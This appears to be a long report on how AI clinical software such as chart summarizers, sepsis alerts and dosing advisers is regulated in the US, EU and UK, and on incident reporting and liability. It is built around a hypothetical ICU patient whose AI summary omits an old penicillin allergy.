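| Sepsis alert that uses live monitor signals | Device | It analyzes a pattern and raises an urgent alarm |
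| Adviser that recommends a norepinephrine rate | Device | It gives a specific instruction for an urgent decision |

The note drafter remains a non-device only while it is limited to documentation. A new feature that proposed a diagnosis for Pike's new fever would have to meet all four criteria. It might well fail the fourth, because a new infection in a patient recovering from septic shock is urgent.

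Record summarizers are the most important case because hospitals already use them widely. The FDA lists patient summaries among the functions that meet the third criterion. For the fourth, it recommends that software identify its inputs and alert the clinician to missing data. A summary drawn from two years of notes should therefore state that it covers only two years. But makers may use other approaches, and they can decide that their product is exempt without asking the FDA.

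The fourth criterion also concerns whether a doctor can review the basis of the advice, not whether that review catches errors. A doctor who follows the summary's link to Pike's allergy field has reviewed the basis and is still wrong. The FDA wants recommendations to rest on inputs that "do not omit material information", and the 2013 note is clearly material, so a tool that never searched for it arguably fails. But nobody outside the company might ever check, and the guidance sets no acceptable error rate.

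The FDA classifies software as a device if it detects sepsis from patient information and raises an alarm, so the sepsis alert would be a device even without the live signals. The status of a risk score without an alarm is less certain. FDA staff said that scores for intensive care patients can qualify for enforcement discretion if they aren't meant to drive urgent decisions, but a sepsis score seems to have no other purpose.

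The norepinephrine adviser would still count as a medical device if it offered three rates instead of one. Offering three might satisfy the third criterion, but the decision would be just as urgent, and software that reads continuous blood pressure fails the first criterion anyway.

Software that advises on vancomycin dosing is harder to classify. It would use daily creatinine results and occasional drug levels, and a pharmacist often has time to check its reasoning. If only one dose were appropriate, the FDA might not enforce the rules, although Devanand and colleagues put drug dosing in their highest-risk tier. The legal test depends on the data used, how direct the advice is and how much time there is to review it, so a dangerous task can go unregulated if a clinician has an hour to check the advice.

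The exemption would probably also let a vendor add a search of old notes for drug reactions, with a link to each source, without seeking clearance. The FDA lists warnings about drug–allergy conflicts as exempt if they meet the fourth criterion. The search would be useful because an ordinary warning system would read only Pike's allergy field and give no warning when someone ordered the penicillin.

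### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

A general chat assistant doesn't fit neatly into these categories because its users decide what to ask. On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. The agency stressed that the paper is not guidance and proposes no change in policy. It also left open whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper describes.

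The FDA suggests placing each software function on two axes. The first is how independently it acts, from giving information, to directing the user toward an action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The second is how serious the consequences could be if someone relied on an incorrect output.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) relays some of the FDA's examples. Advice about hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low and advice about adjusting insulin ranks high, although both only give information. Among actions taken without a clinician, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" wouldn't lower the ranking. It would also consider how a realistic conversation might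 develop, which could catch the shift from a handover note to a question about vancomycin.

Pike's summary would rank low on independence but high on consequence. It is unclear whether the ranking would ever apply to it. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA doesn't say which generative AI functions are devices, or how the two axes relate to its three existing device classes.

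### Testing competence before sale

Nobody can test these devices on every question a doctor might ask. The FDA therefore proposes assessing them somewhat as physicians are assessed, with standardized tests first, then confirmation in clinical settings, then continued checks during use.

The standardized tests would cover up to ten areas, depending on the device. Several of the areas Innolitics lists match problems seen on clinical records. They include whether answers stay consistent when the software is run again, the wording changes or the inputs are reordered, whether the software handles unit conversions and doses adjusted for kidney function, and whether it expresses false confidence. Refusing too much would count as a failure, as it should for a model like MediPhi. None of the ten areas is specifically about leaving facts out of a summary, though "task fidelity" might include it.

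The FDA describes five approaches to clinical confirmation, in order of increasing rigor. A maker could test the device on past patients' data, run it in a hospital without showing anyone the output, have actors play patients, ask clinicians to judge its answers on real cases, or carry out a prospective study. Not every device would need a prospective study.

A language model could grade the results if it were independent of both the device's maker and the developer of the underlying model. This condition is stricter than common research practice, including VeriFact's.

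The FDA would evaluate the finished product as users receive it, not the underlying model alone. This makes sense for chart tools, because the same model can report Pike's reaction when the software sends it her whole file and miss it when the software sends only two years of it. Model developers could voluntarily give the FDA confidential information about training data, known failures and updates, which device makers could then cite. Innolitics notes that the FDA worries developers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information.

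Reports differ on whether any language model has passed through this system. MedTech Dive wrote in September 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. But the FDA cleared UpDoc on 23 December 2025, and Innolitics describes it as a narrow language model function supervised by clinicians. UpDoc's language model handles the conversation, while a fixed protocol determines the decisions. Both accounts may be right if UpDoc was not yet on sale, or if MedTech Dive did not count a product whose decisions come from fixed rules. Either way, UpDoc sets little precedent for a model that reads a whole chart and writes its own advice.

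### More monitoring in exchange for less testing

The paper's most consequential idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before sale if the maker monitored the device more closely afterwards. The maker could repeat the standardized tests, have independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, and look for drift. The FDA also asks how makers should detect and respond to changes that a developer makes to its model.

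Innolitics strongly favors the exchange. It argues that a study before sale covers one version and one group of patients, while monitoring catches failures nobody could have predicted. Innolitics also has a commercial interest, since it helps companies bring AI devices to market and sells the kind of testing involved. Its argument is sound about drift, because a study done before sale can't show how a tool behaves after its vendor replaces the model.

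Monitoring finds an error only after patients have been exposed to it. If 100 intensive care units each checked 60 outputs a month, they would need about two weeks to collect the 3,000 error-free uses that show that dangerous errors occur in fewer than one in 1,000 uses. During that time, the patients would in effect be the test group. That may be acceptable for a summary that a doctor checks against the chart. For software that advises on norepinephrine rates, however, the maker should gather the evidence while doctors set the rate without seeing the software's advice.

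The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing care providers want developers to be responsible for safety and performance because developers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. That is reasonable for the model's general behavior, but a hospital may choose the time range, data connections and note templates, and the developer can't test settings it doesn't know about.

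Business groups worry more about how far the rules reach. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but wants the FDA to keep software that isn't legally a device out of the framework. It warns that poorly calibrated rules, "in either direction", could delay useful tools or discourage investment. Pike's summarizer would probably fall outside the framework under the Chamber's approach.

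The same groups had already disagreed in their responses to an earlier FDA request for comments on monitoring AI devices. MedTech Dive reports that patients wanted stronger reporting after devices are sold, and medical groups wanted manufacturers to do that reporting. Device companies opposed universal new requirements and asked the FDA to use its existing ones.

Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* on 3 November that the FDA plans to develop a policy. Covington warns that this could take months or years. The FDA published a similar discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, followed by an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance only years later. For now, vendors and hospitals have to work with the January guidance on decision support.

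### Two laws in the European Union

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, monitoring, prognosis or treatment of an individual patient. The regulation has no general exemption for advice that a doctor can review. Software that only stores records, transmits them or performs a simple search is not a device. A vendor could present a summarizer as a documentation aid, but one sold to inform treatment decisions is probably a device, even if an identical tool is exempt in the US.

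The class depends on the harm that could result from the decisions the software informs. Under the regulation's Rule 11, such software is normally Class IIa. It moves to Class IIb if a decision could cause serious deterioration or lead to surgery, and to Class III if a decision could cause death or irreversible harm. Pike's sepsis alert and norepinephrine adviser would probably be Class IIb or III. An independent organization called a notified body has to assess any device in Class IIa or above. The maker must then collect and analyze data on how the device performs in use.

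The AI Act adds a second set of duties. It generally treats a device as high-risk if the device contains AI and must be assessed by a notified body. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that only a narrow group, such as some self-certified Class I devices, may fall outside the high-risk category. Makers can combine the paperwork for both laws, and one notified body can check compliance with both.

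| Duty under the AI Act | The maker | The hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Builds the system to record relevant events automatically | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Designs the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it | Assigns people with the training and authority to do so |
| Monitoring | Collects and reviews performance data throughout the system's life | Follows the instructions, watches for risks, and suspends use and tells the maker if one appears |

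The logging duty is less detailed than MedLog. For medical devices, the Act doesn't list the fields a log must contain, so a log might comply without storing the notes that the model received. From such a log, investigators could learn when the software wrote Pike's summary but not whether it had received the 2013 note. The six-month minimum could also conflict with a hospital's plan to delete log text after 90 days.

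The oversight duty goes further than the American fourth criterion because it covers both the software's design and the people who use it. A hospital that made a night doctor responsible for a sepsis alert but gave them no authority to switch it off would probably not comply. However, the Act doesn't limit how many patients each doctor covers, so a doctor with training and authority can still lack time for oversight.

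These duties don't apply to medical devices yet. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the 2026 amendments delay the high-risk rules until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, and until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. The stand-alone category includes systems for triaging emergency patients, so a hospital tool's purpose could affect which date applies. The Medical Device Regulation applies both before and after these dates.

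Besides a delay, industry groups wanted lawmakers to put the AI requirements into the device rules alone, but the compromise of May 2026 kept both laws in force, as MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* reports. A separate proposal from the European Commission's health department would take AI medical devices out of the high-risk rules unless the Commission later put them back. Negotiators had not agreed on this proposal in spring 2026, according to DQS's *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape*. If it passes, the 2028 duties may never apply to most of these devices.

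Even under current law, many tools will fall outside the AI Act's high-risk rules. High-risk systems already on the market before the deadline generally come under those rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Makers and regulators could easily disagree about whether a new language model behind the same screen is a significant change. Pure documentation tools aren't medical devices. A hospital that builds a device for its own patients can avoid most of the Medical Device Regulation if it meets certain conditions, including that no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs. No notified body then assesses the tool, so the high-risk rules probably don't apply either.

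### The United Kingdom

Great Britain still regulates devices under its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older EU law, while Northern Ireland follows the EU's Medical Device Regulation. Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, applies the device rules to software with a medical purpose. Stronger requirements for monitoring after sale took effect in June 2025.

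According to NHS England's 2025 guidance on AI scribes, a tool that only produces a transcript is probably not a medical device, but one that uses generative AI to summarize probably is. Software that wrote Pike's progress note from a recorded round would probably be a device in England, but probably not in the US.

Counting as a medical device doesn't guarantee that software gets much scrutiny. The older rules place a lot of software in Class I, where the maker declares that its own product complies and no outside body checks the evidence. The regulator has long planned to move more software into higher classes, and in September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in health care. Until such rules take effect, an English hospital that buys a Class I summarizer should ask the vendor how often the software omits drug reactions, and test the answer on its own charts.

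## Reporting harm and deciding who is responsible

Suppose the summary on day nine leaves out Doreen Pike's 2013 allergy note. Her doctor orders piperacillin–tazobactam, and a nurse starts the infusion at 10:20. By 10:27 Pike's blood pressure has collapsed, and the ventilator needs much more pressure to fill her lungs.

### The first hour

The nurse would see the collapse immediately, but the team might not recognize it as an allergic reaction. Pike has a new fever and is still recovering from septic shock, so a sudden drop in blood pressure looks like her infection getting worse. Sedation stops her from complaining of a tight throat, and the breathing tube hides any swelling. A blood test for tryptase, which immune cells release in severe allergic reactions, could help, but the level falls within hours.

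If the team does recognize the reaction, the obvious explanation is the error in the allergy field. That error was there before any software read the record, and a doctor who had never opened a summary might have ordered the same drug. The incident form would probably describe a penicillin reaction in a patient with no documented allergy. To connect the reaction with the software, someone has to find the 2013 note, remember that the doctor used a summary that morning, and ask why the summary left the note out.

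In *From model failure to system harm*, Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026) suggest tracing such events through five stages. For Pike, these would be a weakness in the setup (the two-year search window), the model's behavior (the omission), the doctor's response (accepting the summary), the decision (the order) and the harm. They stress that an AI output need not be the only cause. In Pike's case, the nurse's entry, which the software failed to correct, was also a cause.

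### What evidence survives

Some of the evidence can be gone within a day:

| Evidence | What it would show | How the hospital could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and system prompt | Whether the fault happens again on the same chart | The vendor replaces the version |
| Notes that the software fetched | Whether the model ever received the 2013 note | The log holds only links to a chart that has since changed |
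| The summary on the doctor's screen | Whether it omitted the allergy or denied it | A newer summary overwrites it |
| The doctor's edits and clicks | Whether the doctor opened any sources | The system saves only the signed text |
| The allergy field at 10:20 | What a manual check would have found | Staff correct the field, as they should |

A detailed event log would preserve most of this. But a hospital that deletes log text after 90 days unless someone reports a problem will lose that record if nobody suspects the software in that time. Keeping the log unaltered after every serious unexpected event would be safer, whether or not anyone has mentioned AI.

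Missing evidence can also hurt the hospital in court. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that courts may draw adverse inferences when a party fails to preserve or disclose information it controls. Clyde & Co, in *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), advises defendants to keep records of training, validation, warnings and human oversight. The firm also wants clinicians who consult chatbots to write down their prompt and why they agreed with the output. Writing this down is reasonable for an unusual question but not for 12 summaries on a morning round, where the software should save the prompt automatically.

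### Why incident systems miss such cases

Hospitals learn about most mistakes from staff reports. According to *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, this practice assumes that many near misses usually precede a serious event and that witnesses can describe the conditions that led to it. Pike's nurse can describe the collapse in detail, but nobody witnessed the omission.

*AI Safety in Health Systems*, a white paper from the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), gives further reasons why harm goes unreported. Patients and families are often the first to detect harm, but they rarely know that a hospital has used an AI tool. Staff may not know either, because vendors add AI to software that is already in use. Frequent updates can change the risks. Staff may also blame the wrong cause, and an error the software makes consistently can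 seem normal. These reasons come from a workshop and discussions with hospital leaders, developers and regulators, so they are informed opinion, not a measurement of how many events go unreported.

*Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, a survey of Swiss physicians about record systems in general, found that physicians used formal channels to report 70.5% of incidents involving system reliability, but only 29.7% of those involving usability and 36.9% of patient mix-ups. A fact missing from a summary is less obvious than an outage, which everyone notices, so it is much more like the incidents that physicians seldom report.

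Duke Health has added an AI flag to its ordinary incident form. When someone flags an event, a clinical reviewer, a monitor from the AI governance team and the people accountable for the tool join the usual investigation. Joyce and colleagues present this as a way to avoid a second reporting system, which makes sense because nurses are busy. But someone still has to suspect that AI was involved before they use the flag. To avoid relying on that suspicion, a hospital could have software search the AI log after every serious drug reaction and list the summaries that staff opened in the previous 24 hours.

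### Where a report can go

Pike's hospital could report the event outside its own walls in several ways:

| Route in the United States | Who could learn from the report | Main limit in Pike's case |
|---|---|---|
| State reporting system | Other hospitals in the state | The report may mention only a medication error |
| Patient Safety Organization, a federally listed body that collects confidential reports | Participating hospitals | Reporting is voluntary |
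| Device report to the FDA | The maker, the FDA and the public | The summary tool may not be a device |
| ECRI's Problem Reporting Network | Makers, hospitals and regulators | ECRI can recommend changes but not order them |

More than 30 states use a national list of serious events for required or voluntary reporting, according to Joint Commission and NQF (2026). Serious injury from a medication error has long been on that list, so Pike's reaction might well reach a state database without any mention of the summary.

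Pennsylvania's Patient Safety Authority (2025) looked for AI in a limited sample of its reports and found "very few" that described it as a cause. Most of the AI-related reports described the software preventing or detecting a problem, such as a finding that a human had missed on an X-ray. The agency warns that its search misses any report that doesn't contain "AI" or the name of an AI product. Kepner and Jones (2026), in *Patient Safety in Acute and Ambulatory Care in 2025*, analyzed 326,672 reports from one year, too many to reread in search of hidden software faults. Staff who file reports can make these cases easier to find by naming the software and writing "AI" in the description.

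Device law imposes a firmer duty to report harm. US hospitals must tell the FDA and the maker within ten working days about a death that a device may have caused, and must tell the maker about a serious injury. Pike's summarizer is probably exempt from device law, so the hospital probably has no such duty.

Device reports also can't provide an injury rate. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of 266 reports on machine learning devices, in which 16% of the reports described actual harm and 4% described near misses. Nobody knows how many times clinicians had used those devices, and the reports rarely distinguish AI errors from faults in hardware or data transfer. The share of near misses is also suspiciously small, because near misses should greatly outnumber injuries.

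ECRI, a nonprofit that has investigated reports of faulty medical technology since 1972, opened its reporting network to AI errors in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). The service is free, confidential and open to reports of near misses. ECRI's staff investigate each report, tell the sender what they found, and issue hazard reports when they identify a risk. This is probably the best external route for reporting harm from a tool that isn't a medical device, but the investigators will need the hospital's logs and the vendor's cooperation.

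ECRI also surveyed 124 people, most of them in charge of quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the previous year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, and another 35% weren't sure whether they had. About 11 people (9%) reported that an error had reached a patient or affected a decision.

In England too, *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals*, from the national safety investigator HSSIB, reports signs that routes for recognizing and reporting AI incidents aren't mature enough to rely on. HSSIB is now investigating how AI scribes may contribute to harm and expects to publish its findings in summer 2027.

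### Few documented cases

There seems to be no published count of patients injured because a language model misread or omitted something in a hospital record, and no well-documented case from intensive care. The known cases mostly involve other settings or AI scribes.

In one of the closest reported cases, described by Nolan (2025) in Fortune, an AI-generated summary for a London patient wrongly listed diabetes and suspected heart disease, along with a hospital address that didn't exist. He found out when he was invited to a diabetic screening. NHS officials called it a one-off human error. If an incident database used that label, it would not record the case as an AI incident.

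The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes errors collected by a patient watchdog. One scribe replaced a prescribed drug with a similarly named one. Another wrote that a doctor had told a patient to continue Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. OECD's *Ontario Medical AI Scribes Found to Produce Dangerous Errors and Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Ontario's auditor general found that most of the AI scribes approved for doctors produced inaccurate, incomplete or fabricated notes. That finding doesn't include a count of injured patients.

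The best figures from real use come from Kenyan clinics where clinical officers worked with a language model. Sebin and Karaman Sebin report that reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 encounters (7.8%), and that 67 of these ended up in the final documentation. The model also fully removed an existing risk in 118 encounters. In the later trial there, researchers attributed no serious adverse events to the model. Harmful recommendations can therefore be fairly common while injuries remain rare or hard to detect, at least in primary care, where patients are far more able than Pike to survive a mistake.

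The lack of reports is weak evidence that hospital tools are safe. Suppose doctors recognize half of the allergic reactions that follow an omission, link a fifth of those to the software, report half of the ones they link, and mention AI in half of the reports. Only one injury in 40 would then be visible as an AI event:

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025

With 40 such injuries, the chance of finding no reports would still be 36% (0.975⁴⁰). Even with 100, it would be about 8%. The percentages behind this calculation are invented, but none seems especially pessimistic. The lack of reports is some evidence that these tools don't often cause sudden and obvious injuries, because with so many hospitals using them, some of those injuries would probably have become public.

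### The Joint Commission guidance

On 17 September 2025, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group that includes hospitals and technology companies, published guidance for US hospitals. Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* has seven elements:

1. policies and a governance structure
2. patient privacy and transparency
3. data security and limits on data use
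4. ongoing quality monitoring
5. voluntary, blinded reporting of safety events
6. assessment of risk and bias
7. education and training

Under the fifth element, a hospital should treat an AI event like any other patient safety event, recording it internally and then sending de-identified details to an independent body that can look for patterns across hospitals. The guidance favors existing channels, such as Patient Safety Organizations, and justifies voluntary reporting partly as a way to avoid new regulation. Confidentiality may encourage hospitals to report. But voluntary reports will come mostly from hospitals that already look for errors, which could make those hospitals appear more dangerous than less careful ones.

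Fenwick's *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* describes the guidance as non-binding, but it could still matter in a lawsuit. In Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital (1965), the Illinois Supreme Court let a jury consider accreditation standards as evidence of what a hospital should have done. A lawyer for Pike could similarly use the guidance to ask why nobody was monitoring the tool.

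The voluntary certification that followed in June 2026 covers five areas, which Healthcare Dive lists as governance, risk and bias reduction, data management, monitoring and validation, and education. Reporting to an outside body isn't a separate area. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital group, announced in July that it was the first to earn the certification. The process took three weeks, though the group had used its internal framework for four years. Hospitals pay for the assessment, and Becker's Hospital Review's *15 Joint Commission moves in 2026* (2026) notes that it doesn't validate any AI product. A certified hospital could therefore still use a summarizer that misses old allergies.

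### The doctor and the hospital

If Pike or her family sues, the court will have little precedent to follow. 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) notes that few cases about harm from AI have reached the courts. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group led by the legal industry, published a statement on how English law would probably handle such cases, but it doesn't bind judges.

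As Clyde & Co explain, the usual test for clinical negligence still applies. A doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support what they did and that opinion withstands logical analysis. Reasonable care is "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific". A doctor who doesn't understand the tool, or doesn't check its output properly, is at greater risk of being found negligent. A doctor who refuses to use a tool that works may also be at greater risk. For example, a doctor who ignored software that reliably found old drug reactions might have to explain why.

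The software can't be liable, because it has no legal personality, but the hospital can be in two ways. It is liable for its employees' negligence, and an NHS trust also owes patients its own duty, which it can't delegate. Clyde & Co conclude that a trust is unlikely to escape liability by arguing that the tool was defective, because the trust must choose suitable tools and train people to use them. For Pike, this second duty seems more important, because if the hospital set the two-year window and never tested what the window would hide, the bedside doctor had no part in that decision.

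US law is broadly similar but varies by state. AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) reports that malpractice law generally assigns negligence to physicians even when AI is involved, that hospitals may share the risk, and that vendors have had limited exposure to liability.

Pike would also have to prove that she would probably have avoided the injury if everyone had taken reasonable care. Proving this, known as causation, could be the hardest part of her case. The hospital could argue that without the tool her doctor would have read the allergy field and given the same drug. Her lawyers could reply that a properly configured tool would have warned the doctor, and test this by rerunning the frozen chart with her full history. Six warnings in ten reruns wouldn't settle whether a warning was more likely than not, so the lawyers would need many more runs on the version the hospital used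 that day, which the vendor may have withdrawn. Clyde & Co foresee this difficulty in reproducing what AI would have generated if used appropriately.

### The vendor

A patient who can't prove that the doctor or hospital was careless may try to claim compensation from the company that made the tool. In Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, but it may not cover software that isn't part of a physical object. It might therefore cover an X-ray machine with built-in AI but not a chatbot. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing the definition of a product.

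Negligence claims against vendors remain possible. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, the taskforce found that developers of general-purpose models won't usually be liable for harm they couldn't have foreseen. That protects the underlying model's developer more than it protects a company that sells a chart summarizer, since anyone who builds such a tool can foresee that it might leave out an allergy.

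The European Union is about to make such claims easier. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the revised Product Liability Directive, which explicitly covers software and AI. Makers are liable for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault, and that harm can be psychological (Covington, 2025). Linklaters' *The Product Liability Directive* lists new rights to obtain evidence and presumptions of defect and causation. If a vendor refused a court's order to disclose how its product's search worked, the court could presume that the product was defective. This would help a patient like Pike, who could never trace the defect herself.

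The directive applies only to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, as Reed Smith points out, so a summarizer sold in 2025 generally stays under the old rules unless a substantial update makes it a new product. By June only about a third of member states had published draft laws, according to Jones Day (2026). Pike would still have to show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and a hidden two-year limit could be enough to show this. If the vendor had warned clearly about the limit and the hospital chose the product anyway, Pike's claim would more naturally be against the hospital. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) allows national claims based on contract or fault.

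### Contract terms that shift the risk

A contract between a hospital and a vendor can determine who eventually pays. The vendor may promise to cover certain losses, which is called an indemnity, but a liability cap limits the total it will pay, often to a year's fees. If a tool costs $18,000 a year and Pike's claim settles for $2 million, such a cap would leave the hospital or its insurer to pay more than 99% of the settlement.

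Vendors also use contracts to define their role. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* cites Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation as a case where this helped the vendor. The court relied on a software license that left the clinic with final responsibility for interpreting scans. That software was for preventing heart disease, so the case is only a rough guide for software that summarizes charts, but a hospital should expect similar wording in its own contract.

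Under the EU directive, a vendor can't use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured patient. A hospital that can't negotiate a higher liability cap could still insist on notice of model changes, access to the logs and help with investigations. Those terms cost the vendor less than a higher cap, and they would make it possible to find out what happened.

### Whether the doctor who signs is always responsible

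Hospital policies often make the person who signs a note responsible for it. NHS England, for example, tells users of AI scribes that they must check the notes and are responsible for keeping the record correct. This rule makes sense because the doctor is the last person who can stop a drug from being given in error, and a doctor who expected the vendor to take the blame might check the note less carefully.

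But a duty to check doesn't make every missed error negligent, and doctors can detect some errors far more easily than others:

| What went wrong | What the doctor could have done | Who was best placed to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The summary gives creatinine as 1.6, with a link to the result of 2.6 | Open the link, in about 20 seconds | The doctor |
| The summary states that it covers two years and omits the 2013 note | Search the older file before giving a penicillin | The doctor and the hospital |
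| The summary omits the note and doesn't mention the two-year limit | Read hundreds of pages without a reason to suspect anything | The hospital and the vendor |
| The vendor changes the model overnight and it starts to drop allergies | Almost nothing | The vendor, and the hospital if it ignored a notice |

In the first case it is fair to hold the doctor responsible, unless the hospital gave them no time to check. In the third, the doctor could have opened the allergy field, found the same false statement and acted on it, as most competent doctors would. Nobody has time to check every claim on a morning round, so a policy that requires it mainly gives the hospital formal protection. The clinician who signs therefore always has a professional duty to check, but is not always at fault for an error.

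Blaming the doctor can also make the tools less safe. A doctor who expects to take the blame for Pike's reaction has a reason to report a simple medication error and leave out the AI summary. ECRI ranks failure to recognize and report harm fifth among its patient safety concerns for 2026, and a culture of blame eighth. Joyce and colleagues want lawmakers to consider liability protection for hospitals that share information about AI events. Such protection should cover the report but not the underlying facts, or Pike could lose the evidence she needs for compensation. US law already makes roughly this distinction for Patient Safety Organizations, keeping what a hospital prepares for them confidential but not the patient's chart. Lawmakers would need to exclude the AI log from confidentiality as well.
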